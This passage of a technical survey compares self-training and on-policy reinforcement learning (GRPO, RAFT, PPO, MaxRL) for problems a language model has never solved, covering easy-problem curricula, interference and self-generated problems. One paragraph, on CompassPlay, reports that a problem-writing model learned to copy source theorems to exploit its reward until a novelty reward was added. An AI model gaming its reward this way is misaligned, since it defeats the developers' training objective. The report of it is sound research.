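Prakash and Buvanesh recommend training on problems of every available difficulty, since developers usually can't tell in advance which easier problems will transfer. They tested this only on graph search and leave open whether it holds for mathematics or programming.

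### Easy mathematics problems that got in the way

Qu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. Besides training on solution prefixes, they tried adding easy problems to the 256 that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times each. The model solved the easy problems about 30% of the time before training.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
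|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |

At first, the model made faster progress on the hard problems when it trained on easy ones too. But it then leveled off and eventually solved fewer hard problems than when it trained on them alone. Including problems with an initial pass rate of about 60% hurt performance even more than including those at 30%.

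Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency of on-policy reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where the model already gets rewards, which holds back progress on problems where it gets none. The weights derived earlier explain part of this. If each problem again has its own logit and training follows the plain pass rate, raising a problem from p = 0.3 to 0.5 takes 3.6 units of training time, while raising one from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108, or thirty times as long. The delay would do no lasting harm if problems were really independent. But they share parameters, so by the time the model starts solving the hard problem, it may have learned habits that suit the easy ones.

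To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained a model on two problems, one hard and one easy. With the hard problem alone, the model received no reward until it happened to solve the problem once, after which it learned quickly. They then added one of two easy problems with similar initial pass rates. Judging by the model's internal representations, one was the most similar in text to the hard problem and the other the least similar. The least similar problem substantially slowed progress on the hard one. The most similar problem interfered less, but the researchers describe its effect inconsistently, in one place as a slight acceleration and in another as a considerable delay compared with training on the hard problem alone.

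Less practice on the hard problems could also explain the result of the larger experiment, because they make up only a fifth of the data when 1,000 easy problems are included. The early plateau with 256 easy problems is better evidence of interference, because less practice alone should delay progress without stopping it. Training on prefixes also kept pass@1 on the hard problems at 14.0% with 1,000 easy problems included, so the model can learn hard problems even when they are a small share of the data.

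Including the easy problems still raised the model's AIME score by 8 to 12 points and its HMMT score by 6, compared with training on hard problems alone. Developers who want a generally better model might accept worse performance on the hard training problems.

### What could reconcile the two results

The graph problems have more structure in common with one another than the mathematics problems do. The same search procedure solves a graph with five branches of five nodes and one with ten branches of ten nodes. Qu and colleagues picked their easy problems by pass rate, which doesn't measure whether an easy problem and a hard one use the same ideas. Training on an easy counting problem may do little to help a model solve a hard inequality.

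The two experiments also differed in what happened without mixing. Prakash and Buvanesh's model made no progress when trained on hard graphs alone, so an easier graph that led to even one success was an improvement. In the mathematics experiment, training on hard problems alone eventually produced successes. Easy problems were therefore less necessary for getting started, and they competed with the hard ones for the rest of training.

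Training on varied easy problems can keep a model from settling on a narrow method. Looking at only two branches works on one kind of easy graph but fails on graphs with five, and reading the answer off the list fails on longer paths, so a mixture of all the kinds penalizes both shortcuts. Simply adding more problems doesn't necessarily do this. In mathematics, going from 256 to 1,000 easy problems further lowered pass@1 on the hard ones, perhaps because the added problems rewarded the same methods.

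Prakash and Buvanesh tested on new hard graphs, whereas Qu and colleagues tested on the 256 hard problems in the training set, so some of the advantage they found from training on hard problems alone could come from memorization.

Easier problems can also help in mathematics. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, collected MATH problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed 128 times, trained on half of them and tested on the other half. Adding the 6,750 problems of the official training set gave much better results than training on the hard problems alone, and adding just 128 of these, chosen at random, worked about as well as adding them all. For MATH, they trained on the easier problems before switching to the hard ones, so the two didn't compete directly within a training step. For HARP, a collection of competition problems, they mixed the two,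 so separating them isn't always better.

Having easier problems in the training set does not guarantee progress either. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times, and most of them still provided no training signal throughout a GRPO run.

### What applies to filtered fine-tuning

Prakash and Buvanesh, like Qu and colleagues, used on-policy reinforcement learning. Their shared starting point also applies to rejection-sampling self-training, since a problem without a correct attempt contributes nothing under either method. The failure with the wrong easy graphs probably applies too. A filter that checks only the final path would keep attempts that looked at two branches, and fine-tuning on them would make the model more likely to do the same.

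Interference should partly carry over to rejection sampling. When developers keep every correct attempt, the weights are the same as for the plain pass rate, so progress on hard problems starts just as slowly. Averaging over each problem's correct attempts reduces this slow start. In the two-problem calculation, with enough attempts that the weights approach those of log p, the easy problem takes 1.4 units of training time and the hard one takes 5.6, a ratio of four instead of thirty.

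Filtered fine-tuning can also reuse a rare success more than on-policy reinforcement learning, which typically uses an attempt for only one update or a few. Filtered fine-tuning can train on a successful attempt for a whole round, or for every later round, as Polu and colleagues did. Restarting each round from the original model removes habits stored in the weights, though the model can relearn those present in the accumulated data. But repeated training on stored solutions reduces the variety of the model's attempts, which makes a new kind of solution less likely.

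None of these studies repeated the 256-and-256 mixture with filtered fine-tuning, so the size of the interference there is unknown. I expect it would be smaller with a cap on easy problems and a restart in every round. Developers can check with little compute by sampling the never-solved problems again after each round. If none of them is solved after several rounds, switching to different easier problems is more likely to help than training on more of the same kind.

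### Evaluators trained on easier problems

Easier problems can also be used to train an evaluator, a model that judges unfinished attempts at harder problems. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with progress rewards, using two models as provers. One was trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, and the other on a mixture of these and the hard graphs. Both could often solve hard graphs, so the first gave nonzero credit to about 50% of the steps and the second to about 60%.

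The model in training still never learned to solve the hard graphs, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model, so steps that helped a prover did not help the model. Adding the same easier graphs to the training data had solved the task, so here training the model on them worked much better than training its evaluator.

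Polu and colleagues had more success using an evaluator to guide the search for proofs. It estimates how long a proof of each unfinished goal would be, and the search program works on the most promising goals first. They trained the evaluator on searches over theorems from Lean's library, and the same fine-tuning run added the proofs those searches found. The share of problems proved in one search rose from 46.7% to 56.3% on other library theorems, but only from 28.4% to 28.5% on the miniF2F validation problems. What the model learned from the library evidently helped it little in judging competition problems, at least before further rounds of training.

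An evaluator can produce new training examples only by changing what the model tries, because ranking or filtering finished attempts can't help when none of them is correct. It can help with a never-solved problem by guiding the model's search, provided that its judgments remain accurate on problems harder than those it trained on.

### Problems the model writes for itself

When no suitable easier problems exist, the model can try to write them. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) sorts the most helpful generated problems for 100 BeyondAIME questions into five kinds: versions with smaller numbers, versions with simpler conditions, requests for a general formula, intermediate steps, and uses of the same method in a different setting. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) has a model write easier problems like these and puts their worked solutions in the prompt before the original problem. Other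 researchers train models directly on generated problems.

Sundaram and colleagues start with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a teacher and a student. The teacher generates 64 questions with answers, and the student trains on them for ten steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward is the resulting change in the student's accuracy on a sample of the hard problems. The teacher is never shown these problems. When the average reward is high enough, the improved student becomes the new starting point.

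They then trained a fresh student on the hard problems and the generated questions that had led to these improvements. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, this raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on held-out hard MATH problems, from 9.6%, and by 4.2 points on HARP. Making four times as many attempts at the hard problems, without the generated questions, raised it by only 2.8 points on MATH. The generated questions provided 75% of the benefit of the full MATH training set.

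Only 32.8% of these questions came with a fully correct solution, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 63% were well posed. In a comparison run, the teacher was rewarded for writing questions of moderate difficulty for the student. More of its answers were correct (55%), but its questions were much less varied and helped the student less. One of three teachers trained this way wrote questions that led to little or no progress.

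The tolerance for wrong answers may not extend to filtered fine-tuning. If the teacher's answer is wrong, the filter keeps only attempts that reach the same wrong answer, and several epochs of training then reinforce their errors. Few attempts may match a wrong answer, which limits the damage when developers keep every matching attempt. Giving each solved problem equal weight would remove that limit, because those few attempts would together count as much as all the attempts kept for any other problem.

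A program can check formal proofs without an answer key. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 3,323 theorems in Lean. The prover attempted each theorem eight times per round. For every theorem it left unsolved, a second copy of the model wrote a simpler related one, and a third copy scored how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem was. The second copy received the highest reward for theorems that passed this review and that the prover solved only occasionally.

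This experiment is unusually close to rejection-sampling self-training. The prover's training raises the log probability of its correct proofs, apart from a penalty for overlong ones, and excludes theorems that it solves more than half the time. The estimated long-run share of theorems solved was 7% higher with the generated problems than without them. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with them had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per theorem. It had also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the run without generated problems never solved, but it had made about twice as many attempts as that run by then.

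The generated problems had to be relevant to the unsolved theorems. When the second copy wrote problems without seeing those theorems, and without the guide, many were difficult but solvable, yet the prover solved no more of the original theorems than it did without generated problems. Removing only the guide lowered the estimated long-run share from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small difference given that the estimates vary by about 1.1%, but the problems became visibly worse. Over 80% eventually had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems.

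Bailey and colleagues also observed the narrowing that may have hurt the mathematics mixture. When they used another reinforcement learning method, CISPO, the prover's attempts became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either always or never. The second copy, which was rewarded for writing problems of intermediate difficulty, then earned no reward and stopped learning, and the generated problems didn't help.

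Pass rates don't show which of two equally difficult problems would help more. *CompassPlay* (2026) scores each generated problem by how closely its gradient aligns with that of reference solutions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is the inner product from the earlier formula divided by the product of their lengths. In a programming experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the reference was 32 MATH problems with solutions. Average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on programming and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with a reward for difficulty, though the mathematics results varied by about as much between runs.

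Computing this gradient requires a correct attempt, which a never-solved problem without a reference solution doesn't have. For Lean, *CompassPlay* therefore uses theorems that the prover has already solved, and shows each theorem to the model that writes new problems based on it. That model soon learned to copy, and by the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were near-duplicates of the theorems they were based on. The researchers reduced the copying by adding a reward for novelty.

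## Comparison with on-policy reinforcement learning

When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO learns as little from it as rejection-sampling self-training does. The two methods differ in how recent their attempts are, what they do with wrong attempts, and how they weight problems with different pass rates. Experiments can vary each of these separately to estimate how much it matters.

### Groups with no correct attempt

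In GRPO, the normalized reward that multiplies an attempt's gradient is called its advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Qu and colleagues point out that larger batches and longer training don't help while the pass rate stays near zero. Some variants, such as DAPO, replace such problems with others. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue and colleagues) found that this took three to six times as many attempts per batch.

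GRPO also gives no weight to groups in which every attempt is correct, whereas a filter that keeps every correct attempt would store all eight attempts. This difference matters mainly in long rounds.

### What a baseline can and cannot add

Rejection sampling amounts to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0, as Yao and colleagues note, so wrong attempts add nothing to the gradient. Some algorithms instead subtract from each reward a baseline b that doesn't depend on the group's own rewards. The baseline can be a fixed number or the output of a second network that predicts the reward, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO). A failed attempt then has a weight of −b instead of zero, so a group of failures still produces a gradient. Rewards of +1 and −1 have the same effect, because they equal the usual rewards with a baseline of one half subtracted and the result doubled.

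This gradient makes the sampled failures less likely but contains no example of what would have worked. Since the score function averages to zero over all attempts,

mean of ∇ log π(y) over wrong attempts = −∇p / (1 − p).

Pushing away from failures therefore raises the pass rate on average, but only very slightly when p is small. With b = 0.5 and p = 0.001, the average push from one failure is about a thousandth as strong as the push from one success, and at p = 0 it is zero. Individual failures still have full-sized gradients, but these mostly move probability from one wrong solution to another. For example, a model that learns not to multiply 18 pencils by $4 might add the two numbers instead.

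On never-solved problems, a learned baseline also approaches zero as the network learns that the model always fails, so failed attempts change the model less and less. PPO's network also evaluates unfinished attempts, so it could in principle use what it learned from other problems to detect a wrong step. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, PPO did not noticeably increase the share of problems the model could solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.1% of the test problems from OmniMath at least once in 256 attempts before training, 69.2% after PPO and 68.3% after GRPO.

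### Training on correct attempts only

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT and GRPO under closely matched conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a set of about 860,000 math problems, and both methods made four attempts at each problem. Each iteration took 1,024 problems, so RAFT got new attempts after a few updates instead of after a long round. This removes most of the difference in how recent the two methods' training attempts are. The scores are averages over MATH 500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

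| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (correct attempts only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (RAFT with a correction and clipping) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE (rewards of +1 and −1) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored only 0.2 and 0.8 points below GRPO, although it never trained on a wrong attempt. Unlike RAFT, it adjusts for slightly outdated attempts by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It also clips this ratio, so training stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes a limit.

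The correction without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so limiting how far one sampled text can move the model seems essential. In ordinary self-training, a round contains many more updates, so stored texts can move the model much further. A tight clipping limit would soon halt such a round, which is a reason to use shorter rounds as well.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, had dropped quickly. Xiong and colleagues think that wrong attempts help GRPO keep exploring. Raising the upper clipping limit to 0.28 kept RAFT++'s entropy more stable and improved its later results on the Llama model. Raising this limit can therefore provide some of the benefit of wrong attempts without training on them.

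### When penalizing failures helps

REINFORCE penalized every wrong attempt, including those on problems where all attempts failed, and scored below RAFT++ on both models. Xiong and colleagues tested variants of REINFORCE to find out why. Removing problems where all attempts failed produced the largest gain in training reward. Removing problems where all attempts succeeded did little, as did dividing by the standard deviation. The version that removed both kinds of problem scored 56.4 and 28.5 on the two models, about the same as GRPO.

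They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring all-wrong groups, which rejection sampling also does. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that subtracting the group mean alone, which also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, failed to improve the reward. Still, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* supports the practical advice to ignore all-wrong groups, since its method, MaxRL, worked better when it skipped them than when it pushed the model away from the answers in them.

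*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports an apparently opposite result. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind discussed here.) The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with eight attempts per problem, but updated it only on problems where all eight failed. Every update therefore penalized failed attempts, yet the model's pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above its level before this training.

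Xiong and colleagues measured the reward for single attempts, while the later study counted problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Penalizing the most common failures spreads probability over other attempts, which can raise pass@256 without making any solution reliable. The model could also solve many of the problems in these groups and had failed all eight attempts by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that penalties teach a model to solve problems it never solved before.

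The same researchers developed Bayesian Boundary Gating, which gives about two thirds of the weight to problems with no success in eight attempts, 23% to those with one, and nothing to those with four or more. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the untrained model's on four benchmarks, whereas GRPO's fell by 3.2 points on MATH 500 and 6.6 on AIME 2025. But its pass@1 on MATH 500 was about two points lower than GRPO's. The researchers ran each method only once, and the largest gain, ten points on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems.

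### Finding the step that went wrong

Wrong attempts can also be useful without on-policy training. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) measured their value with DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and the smaller models first trained on these solutions.

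The researchers then sampled 100 attempts per problem from the fine-tuned model and kept up to four correct ones. Training on these worked as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the stronger models. Even with a single solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on those of the stronger models by more than a point, probably because its own were easier for it to fit. Adding more correct solutions to a fixed set of problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made results worse. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant or wrong steps that the answer check misses. When they inserted such steps into correct solutions, the trained model did worse than before this extra training.

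To train on the model's wrong attempts, the researchers looked for the step in each one after which the model could no longer recover. The value of a step is the chance that at least one of five continuations from it reaches the correct answer. A drop in value from 0.8 before a step to 0.1 after it suggests that the step is a mistake. They cut each failed attempt off after the first step with the lowest value and paired it with a correct solution for DPO. This worked as well as having eight times as many problems, while training only on the model's correct attempts worked as well as having twice as many.

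The gain looks smaller when measured in errors. On the researchers' fitted curves, eight times as much data cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Pairing whole correct attempts with whole wrong ones did not improve on the initial fine-tuning, so the benefit depended on locating the mistake.

The experiment used stored attempts from a fixed model, so a self-training loop could adopt the method, but it wouldn't help much with a never-solved problem. This is because if every continuation fails, all steps have a value of zero, and the rule selects the first step regardless of its content.

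GRPO gives every token in a wrong attempt the same negative advantage, so it doesn't locate mistakes either, much like the pairing that failed. Fresh sampling may make this less harmful. If a sound step appears equally often in right and wrong attempts, GRPO pushes its probability both up and down, and if an update makes the step too rare, the next batch can correct that. Setlur and colleagues did not test this, because they did not train on-policy.

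### Changing only the weights

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares MaxRL, which averages over each problem's correct attempts, with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that optimizes the plain pass rate. The experiments vary only the weight of each problem and keep the use of fresh attempts and failures the same.

In one test, a network with 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes by training on a million different ones. MaxRL with four training attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. Both results held for every number of test attempts the researchers tried.

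A second test used SmolLM2-360M, trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the same problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes, and their pass@k fell far below the untrained model's. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook both after about 30 passes and exceeded the untrained model's pass@k for much of the run.

With Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the untrained model and GRPO in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. Depending on the benchmark, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than GRPO to reach the same coverage. It also solved a larger share of the training problems at least once.

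Weighting is therefore an important reason for GRPO's poor coverage, and it is the easiest difference for self-training to remove. A filter that keeps every correct attempt uses RLOO's weights, which did worst in the mazes. Averaging over the correct attempts instead gives MaxRL's weights without more sampling.

### A large gap with several causes

Chen and colleagues found a much larger advantage for reinforcement learning in their work on NuRL, which adds hints to failed problems. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, without hints.

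| Model | Untrained | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Rejection sampling, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.6 | 17.1 | 35.9 | 33.8 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.5 | 31.5 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.3 | 70.7 | 79.3 | 79.1 |

For the rejection-sampling baseline, the researchers sampled each training problem eight times from the initial model, kept the correct attempts and fine-tuned on them, with no second round. GRPO used 16 fresh attempts each time it visited a problem and continued until it stopped improving, which took about six days on eight H200 processors. GRPO used fresher attempts, handled failures differently, applied different weights and sampled far more. The gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences, and it doesn't show how well repeated self-training would have done.

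The benchmarks also mix reasoning with other skills. Llama improved from 2.3% to 57.1% on questions about dates, and this benchmark accounts for more than seven points of the 18.8-point gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. The starting score of 2.3% suggests that the model often failed to give answers in the required form, and GRPO may have taught it to do so.

Xiong and colleagues used the same Llama model as the NuRL experiments and also tested it on MATH 500, so the results are roughly comparable. In the NuRL experiments, GRPO scored 56.9 and one round of rejection sampling scored 40.1, a gap of 16.8 points. Xiong and colleagues sampled new attempts in every iteration and got 49.2 for GRPO, 46.1 for RAFT and 47.4 for RAFT++. The training data and settings differed, but the gap in the NuRL experiments is probably larger mostly because rejection sampling stopped after one round.

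### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

Reinforcement learning can raise average accuracy by making a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes. Researchers test whether it does more than this by comparing pass@k at large k before and after training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 OmniMath problems and tested it on 821 others.

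| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became four times as accurate on the training problems but solved fewer of them when given 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families and in programming and visual reasoning. On AIME 2024, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those 20.

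The base models' coverage reflects sound reasoning as well as lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the attempts with correct answers on GSM8K problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. Lower entropy is only part of the reason the trained model lost coverage, because raising its temperature to restore the original entropy recovered only some of the loss.

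The NuRL experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Before GRPO training, Llama solved 96.4% of MATH 500 at least once in 1,024 attempts, so GRPO had little room to improve coverage. On GPQA, GRPO reached 63.4%, and Chen and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 63.6% in one place and 67.2% in another. Since the questions are multiple-choice, these scores also depend heavily on how much the model varies its guesses.

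Chen and colleagues summarize two replies. The ProRL paper, which introduces a method of prolonged reinforcement learning, argues that pass@k fails to rise when training is too short or when models are already strong on the tasks. Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining existing ones. The OmniMath results show that longer training alone isn't enough, since coverage kept falling through step 450. The results don't rule out a different outcome with more varied problems or with tasks that the model had hardly seen.

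### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@k can fall even when a model solves new problems, if it loses more of the ones it used to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tracked problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, while the model stopped solving a growing number of problems it had previously solved. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

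The researchers blame continued training on problems the model has already solved. If the model solves a problem with probability p = 1/8, pass@256 is already almost 1, so raising p further can't improve coverage of that problem, but the update can still make the model's attempts at other problems less varied. By the end of training, problems the model solved in seven or eight of eight attempts made up 64.3% of the updates, up from 16.0%. Stopping after five passes preserved much of the coverage.

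Some of the apparent gains in newly solved problems are due to chance. Suppose a model fails a problem 256 times before training and solves it once in 256 attempts afterward. If the pass rate hadn't changed, that single success would be equally likely to fall in either set of attempts. With five successes, the chance that all of them would fall in the second set is about 3%. Researchers who count newly solved problems therefore need several successes per problem, or a control run without training.

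*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also recommends reporting which problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve, not just its final score. It distinguishes between preserving rare correct solutions, making common ones more reliable and discovering new ones. Most of its own method's advantage comes from preserving rare correct solutions. The evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

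In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report a run in which pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They nevertheless conclude that the model already had the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to detect planted reasoning mistakes, and these worked about equally well at all 13 points in training. This suggests that the model's internal representation of mistakes didn't become clearer. It doesn't show that the model could already solve the additional problems, because a model might get better at producing solutions without getting better at recognizing errors.

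### How more reliable steps can solve new problems

Improving existing abilities and learning new ones may not be entirely separate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes individual steps more reliable, so the model can complete longer solutions. It can then solve problems that had looked impossible for it, even though it has not learned any new kind of step.

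This can happen in self-training too, as it did when GPT-J learned to add longer numbers. Reinforcement learning is more likely to detect the change. A run that makes eight attempts at each problem in each of 20 passes makes 160 attempts per problem, spread over the whole of training, while three rounds of self-training with eight attempts make 24. At a constant pass rate of 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 15% for the reinforcement learning run and 2.4% for self-training. This difference comes from the sampling budget, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same number of attempts. Fresh sampling also helps when the pass rate is rising, because later attempts come from a better model.

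When Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct without solution prefixes on problems it had never solved, it began to earn some reward on about 6% of them. This is not clear evidence of learning, because the untrained model also solved a few of these problems when tested again. The rise in pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9% is stronger evidence, though some of the rise may come from memorization.

Encouraging more exploration did not raise the share of solvable problems. Rewarding higher entropy soon made the model's choices nearly random. Loosening the clipping limit also raised entropy, but the model did not solve noticeably more problems. Training for pass@k instead of pass@1 gave worse results as k increased. When the model's chance p of solving a problem is close to zero, pass@k objectives have almost no successes to reinforce, and when a success does occur, they reduce the difference in reward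 between right and wrong attempts.

The results for MaxRL are consistent with this because its stronger weights help after a rare success has occurred, and the tasks in its experiments provided such successes. When none occur, as on the hard graphs that Prakash and Buvanesh studied, the success rate can stay at zero throughout reinforcement learning.

Unsolved problems can be valuable training material once outside help makes success possible. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, training on 128 problems that the models could not solve, with a teacher-guided curriculum, matched or beat ordinary GRPO training on all 2,000 problems, averaged over nine benchmarks. It also raised pass@k on AIME at every k up to 256. The comparison changes both the problems and the guidance, so it does not separate their effects.

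### What each repair changes

Self-training and on-policy reinforcement learning both need a correct attempt before they can learn from a problem, so most fixes for never-solved problems don't make self-training more like on-policy reinforcement learning. Hints, partial solutions and easier problems provide help that ordinary reinforcement learning also lacks. Weighting and learning from failed attempts matter mainly once the model succeeds at least occasionally.

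| Repair | Pass rates it helps | What it needs from outside | Difference from reinforcement learning it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter rounds with clipping | Above zero | Nothing, but sampling must be more frequent | Most of the difference in freshness |
| Averaging over each problem's correct attempts | Low but above zero | Nothing | Weighting, with more emphasis on hard problems than in GRPO |
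| More attempts at hard problems | High enough for a success within the budget | Compute | Weighting, if the extra correct attempts count separately |
| Training against the first serious mistake | Above zero, so that some continuations succeed | A correct solution to the same problem | Use of wrong attempts |
| Keeping the sound steps of failed attempts | Any below one | A critic model | Part of the difference in using wrong attempts |
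| Showing the answer | Near zero, if the answer helps to find the reasoning | The answer key | None |
| Partial solutions | Near zero | A worked solution to each hard problem | None |
| Multiple-choice or cloze versions | Near zero, for problems with short answers | The answer key and a way to write the new versions | None |
| Partial credit for progress | Near zero | Reference solutions or a critic model | None, and it needs graded rewards |
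| Training on easier problems | Near zero, if the problems share skills | Suitable problems or a model that can write them | None |
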